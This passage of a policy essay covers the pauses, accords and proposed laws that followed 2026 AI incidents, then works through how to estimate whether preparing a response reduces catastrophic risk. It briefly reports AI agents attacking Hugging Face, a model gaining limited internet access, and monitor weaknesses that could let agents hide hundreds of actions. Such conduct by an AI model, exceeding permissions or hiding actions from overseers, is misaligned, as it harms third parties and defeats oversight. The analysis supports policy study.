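On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

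### How much the companies stopped

| Response | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Other kinds of training |
| Anthropic's summer pauses | External hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Less risky training |
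| OpenAI's September pause | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Security testing |
| OpenAI's shelved release | The public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date reported | Sales of earlier models |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects and product sales |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of each new frontier model to make later models more capable | 14 days per model | Safety and security work |

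These measures bound only the companies that adopted them, and each company could end its own whenever it chose. OpenAI's September pause comes closest to a drastic response, because it covered both training and internal use of the company's best models. OpenAI says the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But it lasted 11 days, which is very short even for an industry that moves this fast.

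That pause is also evidence, at least for one company, against the worry that small incidents make people complacent. OpenAI reacted more strongly to the second incident than to the first, though the second was milder. It paused one kind of training in July, after hundreds of agents attacked another company. In September, when a single model gained limited internet access, it stopped much more.

Anthropic's delay is longer, at six weeks. Amodei argues that this is substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, so six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of it.

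The delay looks smaller given how much Anthropic has sped up. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If that pace held and Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks, it would still make about 77% more progress over the year than at the old pace. The actual delay stops less than that, because smaller research projects are still running.

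Anthropic's reassignment of staff may matter more than the dates of its pause. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) thought these moves made the announcement more than a delay. If the staff stay in their new jobs, the effect will last beyond January.

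Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The author still believes the company moved something, because in its stock-market filing of 26 October Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there could have legal consequences. That is fairly good evidence that the delay is real, though not that it is exactly six weeks.

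The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and which as capabilities research. It is also mild compared with other proposals. AI Futures Project had proposed that only models at least nine months old should help with AI research, a wait almost 20 times as long, and Amodei himself suggests that the law should start with 60 to 90 days.

### What governments and the public did

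Some of the political pressure came from people who build AI. By the end of July, OpenAI researchers and others had signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which argued for preparing to slow down, an easier position to sign than a demand to stop. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted the text. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that society might need "the option to buy time", but that nobody yet had the tools to slow all the leading developers together.

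The US government chose voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Three days earlier Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

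The rest of his policy is consistent with this. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that he signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI and chose a voluntary partnership in which intelligence agencies screen new models before release.

The White House also announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds in his second essay. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. An agreement on limits looked distant. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in mid-September that China was calling the slowdown campaign a "Cold War tactic". One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown might be harder to agree on than Cold War limits on nuclear weapons were.

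Proposals were made in Congress, but none became law. Amodei's outline is among the more detailed. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally, or selling it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and a regulator could block the dangerous ones. The regulator would also set capability thresholds that companies could not cross without adequate safety measures. If Congress passed this and the regulator chose strict thresholds, it would be a drastic response.

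OpenAI's proposal also uses thresholds, starting with whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. It would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. The proposal leaves out what the government would do and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

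Whether any of this passes depends partly on who controls Congress. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) expected the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and saw growing calls for new restrictions. One dispute is whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. Amodei says states should be free to go further in most areas. But after a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October, one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part on state laws.

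Public opinion would probably allow a slowdown. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (Молотов, 2026) reports that about half of respondents in a poll of six countries, including the United States, thought developers should pause work on more powerful systems. Support for a pause may therefore depend a good deal on how pollsters ask the question.

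AI researchers are also divided. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 of them between 1 and 9 October. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, almost 40% wanted to slow development, 15.7% (about 16 people) wanted a temporary pause, and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace.

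The same researchers were less gloomy than the headline suggests. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while about 29% expected it to be bad. The largest group, 38%, thought the main danger over the next ten years was people misusing AI, for example in cyberattacks, rather than AI escaping control.

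Cybernews asked these questions only after the incidents, so the survey can't show that the incidents changed anyone's mind. With 103 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points, and researchers who answer an online survey about AI risk may not be typical.

### Which conditions the break-in met

Of the eight conditions for an effective warning shot, the Hugging Face attack did well on some that a pandemic would probably fail. OpenAI itself said that AI was responsible, so nobody could seriously doubt it. The attack was over in three days, too quickly for people to get used to it.

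It is harder to say whether the warning came in time. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". If they are right, the warning came early enough to be useful but left little time to act.

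The public felt the attack much less viscerally than Altman did. Most people have never used Hugging Face, and nobody lost power, money or a relative. The attack may have surprised politicians more than specialists, who had discussed this kind of behaviour for years.

The backlash was limited. People called for slower development, but investors were still eager to fund AI companies. Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November, four months after the break-in, raised $81 billion, the most of any listing on record. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, American utilities cancelled reactors partly because nuclear power had become a worse investment.

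The condition that somebody has a workable policy ready was only partly met. Several groups had plans, including a draft treaty, but the US government had no tested way of checking what AI companies were doing, as "Pacing the Frontier" pointed out. Most of the response consisted of voluntary promises, which were the easiest thing to agree on quickly.

### What the incidents caused

The incidents almost certainly caused OpenAI's two pauses. Each pause followed an incident within days or weeks, and OpenAI gave the incident as its reason, despite having a commercial interest in continuing. The incidents probably also caused Anthropic's summer pauses, which covered the kind of testing that had gone wrong.

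The incidents' influence on the wider campaign for a slowdown is less clear, because that campaign had already begun. On 9 July, two days before the attack started, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that AI Futures Project was calling for superintelligence to be delayed until 2040. Amodei's position did change over the summer. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued for laws on testing AI models, and by September he also wanted slower progress.

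He attributes the change to the Hugging Face attack and to much faster AI progress since roughly the summer, which he says came mainly from AI systems helping to build their successors. He also says that a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of powerful models from the weak ones they had. By that reasoning, he would have come to favour slowing down eventually as models improved, and the attack probably made him do so sooner.

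Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. In September Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) attributes the company's internal debate to rapid progress, and says the break-in made the fears in that debate concrete.

By November, AI progress was causing more alarm than the break-ins. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls METR's report on Anthropic's pace, published on 5 November, the most influential new evidence. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, so they must have started by about 20 August, before Amodei publicly promised to let evaluators in. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so other people can't properly check the finding. The finding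 still worried people who had paid little attention to Hugging Face.

Amodei says that no safety or security incident caused the November delay. In September, though, he had written that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face attack in July had happened to it. Anthropic later delayed training its next model because it decided that the model needed a higher standard of security and alignment than the company had reached. No new incident triggered the delay, but the July attack may have helped to raise that standard.

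Commercial interest could explain some of this too. Well before the incidents, critics had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to protect itself from competitors. In 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser, said it was doing this through "fear-mongering". Strict rules might suit a large company that can afford to comply with them. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge, according to UA.News, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, while the argument over AI is very public. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for damage even if they follow the rules, which he would be less likely to want if he were mainly seeking protection.

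The listing is a weak explanation for the delay. In its filing, Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a risk and warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but Tech Trenches points out that a major index was adding the company at the close of trading that day, so funds that track the index had to buy. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors liked the delay, though they clearly weren't frightened by it.

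For these reasons, the incidents made less difference than the list of responses suggests. If faster progress alone would have led to the same essays, pauses and accord by the spring of 2027, the incidents made people pay attention about six months earlier. That could still be very valuable, because in a race this fast, six months might determine whether inspectors are in place before a dangerous system exists.

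### A fast reaction without a binding limit

Ben can point out that nobody died in the break-in, yet it led to responses that few people would have expected before 2026. The accord came 11 weeks later. Congress took about as long after the September 11 attacks, which killed almost 3,000 people, to pass the law that put the US government in charge of airport screening. The heads of two fiercely competing companies also publicly asked for limits on their own products.

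Anna can answer that Congress passed a law in 2001, whereas the accord is only a promise. A promise is quick to sign because it requires no vote and isn't binding. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, which is the trust problem from the race models.

Outside evaluators could reduce the problem, but Mother Jones notes that their access still depends on the companies. This includes the access Anthropic has promised to six METR staff. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified this.

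Some critics think even a binding version of Amodei's plan would be too weak. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), writing for AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to copy its safety practices but also to race towards superintelligence.

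The lack of a law by early December is weak evidence that none will come. Congress took 17 months to pass its oil pollution law after the Exxon Valdez spill, and 22 months to pass Dodd-Frank after the 2008 financial crisis. On those schedules, a law prompted by the July break-in would arrive between December 2027 and May 2028. But Amodei feared a far more destructive swarm within 6 to 12 months, a period that ends in September 2027. If he is right about the technology, a law passed as quickly as those two could come too late.

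## How to calculate whether a response could tip the outcome

Whether a law arrives in time is one of several uncertain steps between someone's effort to prepare a response and a catastrophe that never happens. An incident has to occur before the point of no return, governments have to respond in a way they otherwise wouldn't have, and the response has to make people safer. Multiplying the steps gives an estimate of what the effort achieves:

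fall in risk = P(incident in time) × rise in P(response given the incident) × fall in P(catastrophe) that the response causes

P stands for probability. Suppose a group drafts a law to halt large training runs and trains officials to enforce it. The numbers here are invented. There is a 40% chance of a serious incident in time. If one happens, the chance of a drastic response is 10% without the group's work and 15% with it. After the incident, the risk of catastrophe is 30% if governments don't respond and 20% if they do. The group's work therefore lowers the risk by:

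0.4 × (0.15 − 0.10) × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.002

That is 0.2 percentage points, or 20 basis points. The response itself lowers the risk by ten percentage points, 50 times as much. The group's expected effect is smaller because it has only a 2% chance (40% of five percentage points) of bringing about a response that would not have happened otherwise.

These numbers fit Anna and Ben's forecast if the risk is 14% when no incident occurs. The overall risk is then 20% without the group and 19.8% with it.

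Twenty basis points is probably too high for one organisation, because raising the chance of a response by five percentage points would be a large change in what governments do. An organisation that raised that chance by 0.1 percentage points would lower the risk by 0.4 basis points. To reach Anna's ceiling of one basis point, it would have to raise the chance by 0.25 percentage points.

### Responses that backfire, and averages that mislead

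Suppose the response has a 30% chance of raising the risk by ten points instead of lowering it by ten, perhaps because it binds only the careful developers. On average it then lowers the risk by four points (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10), and the group's contribution falls from 20 basis points to 8. If the chance of backfiring were 50%, the contribution would be zero, and above that, making the response more likely would raise the risk on average.

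A group can also improve a response without making it more likely. Suppose better drafting made the halt lower the risk by 12 percentage points instead of 10, while the chance of a halt stayed at 10%. The gain would be 0.4 × 0.10 × 0.02, or 8 basis points. If Ben is right and governments are already 60% likely to respond, the gain from the same drafting would be 48 basis points. So people have more reason to work on improving a response when they are more confident that an incident will provoke one.

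Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives the example of a box that contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One is practically impossible and pays $1,000, and the other is trivially easy and pays $1. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about half, so multiplying them values an attempt at about $250. An attempt is actually worth less than $1, because the large prize comes only with the practically impossible puzzle.

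Warning shots could work the same way. Suppose half of all serious incidents are spectacular but involve ordinary misuse. The group's work raises the chance of a response to these by nine points, but the response lowers the risk of catastrophe by two points. The other half are obscure signs that developers are losing control. The group raises the chance of a response to these by one point, but the response lowers the risk by 18 points. The averages are still five points and ten points, yet the group achieves about 7 basis points instead of 20. It is safer to calculate the effect separately for each kind of incident and then add the results.

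### Pushing an uncertain outcome

Tipping means changing the outcome from catastrophe to safety, or the reverse. In the main example, the group has about a 1 in 500 chance of doing this. The effect of any response depends partly on how close the outcome already is to tipping.

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) compares two campaigns for a bill in a city council. In one, the members are undecided and will make up their own minds. In the other, they will follow the mayor, who has already decided, though the campaigners don't know which way. The campaigners may give the bill a 50% chance in both cases, but lobbying the members seems much more useful in the first.

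Forethought, a research organisation, uses log-odds to model whether a response could tip the outcome. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 50% risk has odds of 1 and a 95% risk has odds of 19. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The model assumes that a given effort changes the log-odds by the same amount wherever they start. Lowering the log-odds of catastrophe by one divides the odds by about 2.7, and lowering them by four divides the odds by about 55.

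| Starting risk | Risk after a push of one unit | Fall | Risk after a push of four units | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 1.3 points | 0.04% | 2 points |
| 20% | 8.4% | 11.6 points | 0.5% | 19.5 points |
| 50% | 27% | 23 points | 1.8% | 48 points |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 points | 26% | 69 points |

An effort that lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by one unit reduces the risk most when the risk starts near 50%. At 2%, there is little risk to remove, and at 95%, a modest effort still leaves catastrophe likely. For a very small effort, the fall in risk is α × p(1 − p), where p is the starting risk and α is how far the effort lowers the log-odds.

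A large push of four units does the most good where the risk is 95%, although one unit does little there. People who think catastrophe is nearly certain can therefore dismiss ordinary safety work and still want a worldwide halt without contradicting themselves. Nobody knows how many units a halt would amount to, and Forethought warns that α varies enormously between problems.

People are also unsure what the true risk is. If p̄ is the average of the values they consider possible, the expected fall from a small effort is:

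α × (p̄(1 − p̄) − variance of p)

Someone certain that the risk is 50% expects a fall of 0.25α. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 95% also forecasts 50%, but the variance is 0.2025 and the expected fall is only 0.0475α, because the outcome is nearly settled either way. In the extreme case, Anna and Ben's 20% could mean a one in five chance that catastrophe is inevitable and a four in five chance that it is impossible, so no small effort would achieve anything.

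That extreme is unlikely. Forethought estimates that this kind of uncertainty makes trying to help a surviving civilisation flourish about 60% less valuable, and thinks it lowers the value of work on survival by less. This is partly because there is more evidence about survival. Nuclear near misses, for example, seem to rule out the idea that humanity was always going to be safe. Forethought also considers even a twofold correction minor compared with the other uncertainties in these questions.

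*Dissolving AI Risk* gives an example of such a spread, with a 33.2% chance that the risk of catastrophe from losing control of AI is below 1% and a 7.6% chance that it is above 35%. A small push has about 23 times as much effect when the risk is 35% as when it is 1%. So although worlds with a risk above 35% are less than a quarter as likely as those with a risk below 1%, they contribute more to the expected benefit, unless catastrophe is almost certain in them. An organisation might therefore reasonably plan for a world more dangerous than the one it thinks most likely.

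### Thresholds nobody can see

Political decisions often change less smoothly than in the log-odds model. Support for a halt may have no effect until it reaches a threshold, and then decide the outcome. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models problems this way and suggests that political lobbying may be one of them. People can't tell beforehand where the threshold is, so they have to treat each bit of progress as having some chance of crossing it.

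Suppose governments will order a halt once public support for one reaches a threshold, and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 80%. Each percentage point of support gained within that range has a 1 in 30 chance of causing the halt, so a campaign that raises support from 60% to 63% has a 1 in 10 chance. Nine times in ten the campaign makes no difference, because governments would have acted at 60% or still won't act at 63%. But if a halt lowers the risk by ten percentage points, the campaign lowers it by one point on average, so a failed campaign wasn't necessarily a mistake.

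If support has reached 60% and governments haven't acted, the threshold must be above 60%, and each further percentage point has a 1 in 20 chance of being decisive. That assumes some level of support would be enough. If there is a 40% chance that governments will never order a halt, whatever the public wants, each point's chance of being decisive falls to 3 in 100.

People are often unsure of the cost of solving a problem by a factor of ten or more. It then makes sense to treat each doubling of the cost as equally likely to contain the threshold. If the cost lies between x and y, other people will spend z₀, and an extra contribution would bring the total to z₁, *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives the chance that the contribution is decisive as:

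log(z₁ ÷ z₀) ÷ log(y ÷ x)

Suppose others will spend $100 million on preparing an international halt, and a donor could add $10 million. If the cost of success could be anything from $50 million to $500 million, the donor has about a 4% chance of tipping the outcome. If the cost could be anything from $10 million to $10 billion, the chance is 1.4%.

A donor who relied on a single best guess of $105 million would think the $10 million was certain to be decisive. Few people would make the mistake so openly, but the essay suggests that people working on AI often overestimate the chance that their own efforts will decide the outcome. It recommends a "moderate fatalism", in which people expect that their efforts won't be decisive but still think the small chance that they will be is worth the effort.

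*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* suggests a rough test for this sort of ignorance: no tenfold range of resources seems more than 30% likely to contain the amount needed. If the 30% is spread evenly over such a range on a log scale, doubling all the resources has about a 9% chance of solving the problem. That is close to the 10% reference point in the essay on tractability.

### When a response is a bad sign

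The formula uses the fall in risk that the response causes, but forecasters usually estimate how likely a catastrophe is in futures where governments respond and in futures where they don't. These can differ in direction, so a response could lower the risk even if a catastrophe is more likely in the futures where governments respond.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 50% risk of catastrophe, or mild, with a 5% risk. Governments respond in 60% of dangerous worlds, where alarming incidents are more common, and in only 10% of mild ones. A response halves the risk in either world. The table shows what happens in 4,000 possible futures.

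| | Futures | Catastrophes | Share ending in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous world, response | 1,200 | 300 | 25% |
| Dangerous world, no response | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| Mild world, response | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mild world, no response | 1,800 | 90 | 5% |
| All futures with a response | 1,400 | 305 | 21.8% |
| All futures without a response | 2,600 | 490 | 18.8% |

The response halved the risk every time, but catastrophe is still more common where governments responded, because most of the responses happened in dangerous worlds. If governments responded in every future, the risk would be 13.75%, compared with 27.5% if they never did. Responding therefore lowers the risk by almost 14 points, but someone who compared only the last two rows would think it raised the risk by three.

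Statisticians call this confounding. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022), describes how it affects conditional prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome and get their money back unless some condition occurs. For example, a market may give a 90% chance that carbon emissions will rise if governments sign a climate treaty, and a lower chance if they don't. The treaty might cause the rise, or it might have no effect and governments might sign it because rising emissions have frightened voters.

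A decision can also reveal something about the people who made it. In 2022, a market implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. The danger of a clash between aircraft probably explained part of the gap. But Dynomight notes that the declaration would also suggest NATO's leaders were aggressive and might take other risks. Similarly, a government that halted AI training might know something alarming that it hadn't published, which would make the halt look worse than it was. Or it might be competent and likely to handle AI well in other ways, which would make the halt look better than it was.

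Dynomight's later essay *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* uses standard notation for the difference. P(A|B) is the probability of A if you observe B, and P(A|do(B)) is its probability if you make B happen. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that vitamin D itself lowers the risk of death only slightly, if at all.

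Incidents present the same difficulty. In the main example, an incident would raise a well-informed forecast from 20% to 29%, because incidents are more common when AI is dangerous. But the incident itself may not have made anyone less safe, and if it led to a response, it made people safer. When the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project said that a series of AI disasters would barely raise their forecast, their answer combined what the disasters would reveal about how dangerous AI is with what people would do in response.

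### How to word the question

This matters because organisations are starting to use conditional forecasts to judge policies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) presents its conditional forecasts as a way to study how policy interventions and AI capabilities affect catastrophic risk. Such forecasts could help a great deal if the questions are about causes.

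A good question for forecasters would describe the incident, the date and everything governments know at that point. It would then ask them to imagine that a coin toss decides whether a specified halt to large training runs begins the next day, and to give the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 for heads and for tails. The toss gives no information about how dangerous AI is or how competent governments are, so the difference between the forecasters' two answers is their estimate of the halt's effect. The question "If governments halt large training runs by 2030, how likely is an AI catastrophe by 2100?" would be badly worded, because forecasters might also consider what sort of world leads governments to order a halt.

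The question must also say what happens if the coin lands tails. Forecasters can then compare two specified courses of action, such as a two-year halt with inspectors and the same two years under existing law. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's article at AI Snake Oil, Malcolm Sharpe argues that AI has no clear baseline without mitigation, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of improving a product. He concludes that estimating probabilities is useless for AI policy, but that goes too far, because comparing two specified courses of action doesn't require a baseline without mitigation.

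Asking about dangerous and mild worlds separately also helps. In the example with 4,000 futures, forecasters would say that a response lowers the risk from 50% to 25% in dangerous worlds and from 5% to 2.5% in mild ones, so the halving would be obvious. However, they would have to agree on what counts as dangerous, and Dynomight doubts that people can identify and separate every relevant difference.

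Fixing the date matters because governments may learn more before they decide. Dynomight illustrates this with a bet on two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. People buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund. If bidders expect to find out what coin B is before the market closes, they should pay more for it, even though coin A is the better bet today. They will win if coin B always lands heads and get their money back if it doesn't. When someone ran the experiment, people did bid more for coin B.

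A treaty could benefit from the same effect. If forecasters expect governments to sign it only after research has shown that it would work, they will estimate a low risk if governments sign, no matter how doubtful the treaty looks now.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson, the economist who invented this use of markets, replies that the bias appears only when new information arrives after people set prices and before someone decides. His remedy is to announce the timing of the decision just before it is made and let people with inside information trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. This could work well for a government that has to decide tomorrow whether to order a halt. It is less useful to a charity deciding today whether to prepare one, because the crucial information will come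 from an incident that nobody has seen yet.

Deciding by an actual coin toss would be better still. Dynomight suggests promising to decide at random one time in 20 and cancelling the bets the other 19 times. No government should choose a worldwide halt by lottery, but a regulator could pick at random which AI companies to inspect first. Close votes could also work, since a bill that passes by one vote is almost a coin toss. Researchers can survey people about an imaginary coin toss for free, but nobody will ever be able to score the answers.

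### When somebody else would have acted

The rise in P(response) also has to allow for what other people would do. Suppose a group writes a draft law, and the chance of a response is 15% if anyone has a good draft ready and 10% if nobody does. If there is an 80% chance that another organisation would have written an equally good draft, the chance of a response without the group is 14%. The group therefore adds one percentage point, not five, and its contribution falls from 20 basis points to 4.

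Cotton-Barratt makes the same comparison for research. If the other organisation would have done the same work later, the group's value depends on timing. Having a draft law ready six months sooner is worth little in a quiet year, but may be worth almost everything if the incident happens during those six months.

The other organisation will also do something else with its time. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives an example from malaria prevention. A charity spends $1 million on bed nets, but if it hadn't, the British government's aid department would have spent $500,000 on them. The department instead spends that money on something half as valuable. The charity's counterfactual impact is therefore $750,000 worth of nets, compared with $500,000 if the department's money had been wasted.

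The same reasoning applies to the draft law. If the other organisation no longer has to write it and does something half as useful instead, there is an 80% chance of gaining another 10 basis points, which raises the group's expected total from 4 to 12 basis points. Being replaceable reduces a group's impact much less if its rivals have other useful work to do, and groups can make sure they do by telling one another their plans.

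### Sharing the credit

People's individual counterfactual impacts often don't add up to what they achieved together. Suppose a halt that lowers the risk by ten points needs a legislature to pass it, a group to draft it and an agency to enforce it. It would fail if any one of them were missing, so each can truthfully claim all ten points, and the claims total 30. If two groups had equally good drafts, neither group made any difference, because the legislature could have used the other's draft.

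Sempere recommends dividing the credit with Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine the participants arriving one at a time, and give each the value that their arrival adds. Then average over every possible order. With one legislature and two groups, A and B, there are six orders:

| Order of arrival | Whose arrival makes the halt possible |
|---|---|
| Legislature, A, B | A |
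| Legislature, B, A | B |
| A, legislature, B | Legislature |
| B, legislature, A | Legislature |
| A, B, legislature | Legislature |
| B, A, legislature | Legislature |

The legislature's arrival decides the outcome in four of the six orders, so it gets two thirds of the credit, or 6.7 points. Each of the two groups gets a sixth, or 1.7 points. With a third group, the legislature would get three quarters and each group a twelfth. When the halt needs a legislature, a drafter and an agency, each gets a third. Shapley values always add up to the total, and interchangeable participants get equal shares.

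Choosing projects by counterfactual impact can lead people to pick worse ones. In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob each have $1,000. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If each of them maximizes counterfactual impact, they will choose the joint project, because each can claim all 15 units. But the separate projects produce 20 in total. With Shapley values, each gets credit for only 7.5 units from the joint project, compared with 10 from a separate one, so they choose the separate projects.

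A foundation that funds several parts of one plan is especially likely to double count. If a halt needs the drafter, the legislature and the agency, and the foundation pays to strengthen the drafter and the agency, each of the two may report that it reduced risk by 20 basis points. But if each needs the other, the two grants together reduced risk by 20 basis points, not 40.

Shapley values are much less helpful to a group deciding what to do next. If group B is certain to finish its draft, group A's draft will change nothing, even though its Shapley value is 1.7 points, so group A should work on something else. But if each group assumes that the other will finish a draft, there may be no draft when the incident comes, so the groups have to talk before relying on the counterfactual.

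The shares also depend on how one counts the participants. Sempere imagines a charity whose vaccination reminders, combined with a government's clinics, lead to another 500,000 vaccinations. The charity gets credit for 250,000 if the government counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten essential departments. Nobody can list every official, voter and journalist who helped bring about a halt, and the number of combinations doubles with each added participant.

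Sempere later called Shapley values "even more impossible" to measure than randomised trials for existential risk, and suggested roughly reducing an estimate based on the number of people or steps it depends on. That is reasonable for claiming credit. But the formula for preparing a response already includes the chance that governments won't act, so dividing its result by the number of participants gives a share of the credit instead of the difference the group makes.

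### Which inputs matter most

Doubling any of the three factors doubles the result, so the factors people know least about matter most. The ranges below are again illustrative. Each row changes only one factor in the main example.

| Factor | Low value | High value | Effect of the group's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident in time | 20% | 60% | 10 to 30 basis points |
| Rise in the chance of a response | 0.1 points | 10 points | 0.4 to 40 basis points |
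| Fall in risk that the response causes | −5 points | 15 points | −10 to 30 basis points |

The chance of an incident matters least in this calculation, because few people who follow AI would now put it very low. The main doubt is whether a serious incident will come early enough. Mandatory incident reports would help people judge this, especially if they showed how quickly near misses were becoming more serious.

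The rise in the chance of a response has by far the widest range, at a factor of 100. The record of past disasters can narrow the estimate of the overall chance of a response. The Option Space calls for more clarity about the mechanism as well as the precedents, which matters here because a frequency alone doesn't show how much preparation added to that chance. Similarly, the pauses of 2026 are evidence that companies react to incidents, but not that any outside group's plans made them react.

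It would be more useful to compare similar proposals made after the same disaster, some with a finished draft and an organised campaign behind them and some without. Sempere considers testing lobbying across different times and places, measuring success by new laws, but thinks there are too few cases for this to work in practice. Researchers could borrow cases from aviation, finance and public health, but they would have to assume that AI is similar.

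The group could do good or harm, depending on the effect of the response it promotes. When the response has a 30% chance of backfiring, the group's work is worth 8 basis points on average. If the group could find out beforehand whether the response would backfire, and drop it if so, its work would be worth 14, so testing a plan first could add up to 6 basis points. A small trial could show whether inspectors can find hidden training runs, whether work moves to careless developers, and whether researchers use the extra time for safety. It wouldn't measure the risk of extinction, but it would show whether a halt was likely to do the things that are supposed to lower that risk.

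Writing the factors down also shows people what they disagree about. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a long dispute in California involving oil companies, fishermen, environmental groups and government agencies. After analysts introduced an explicit model, the participants began arguing about particular assumptions and goals, and 20 of 22 organisations agreed on the same plan. The legislature then passed it almost unanimously. An argument about AI will be harder to settle, since nobody can inspect the catastrophe. Even so, if one person thinks preparing a halt is worth half a basis point and another thinks it is worth 40 basis points, they might find that they agree about incidents and halts, and differ only over how much a well-prepared group can influence a frightened government.
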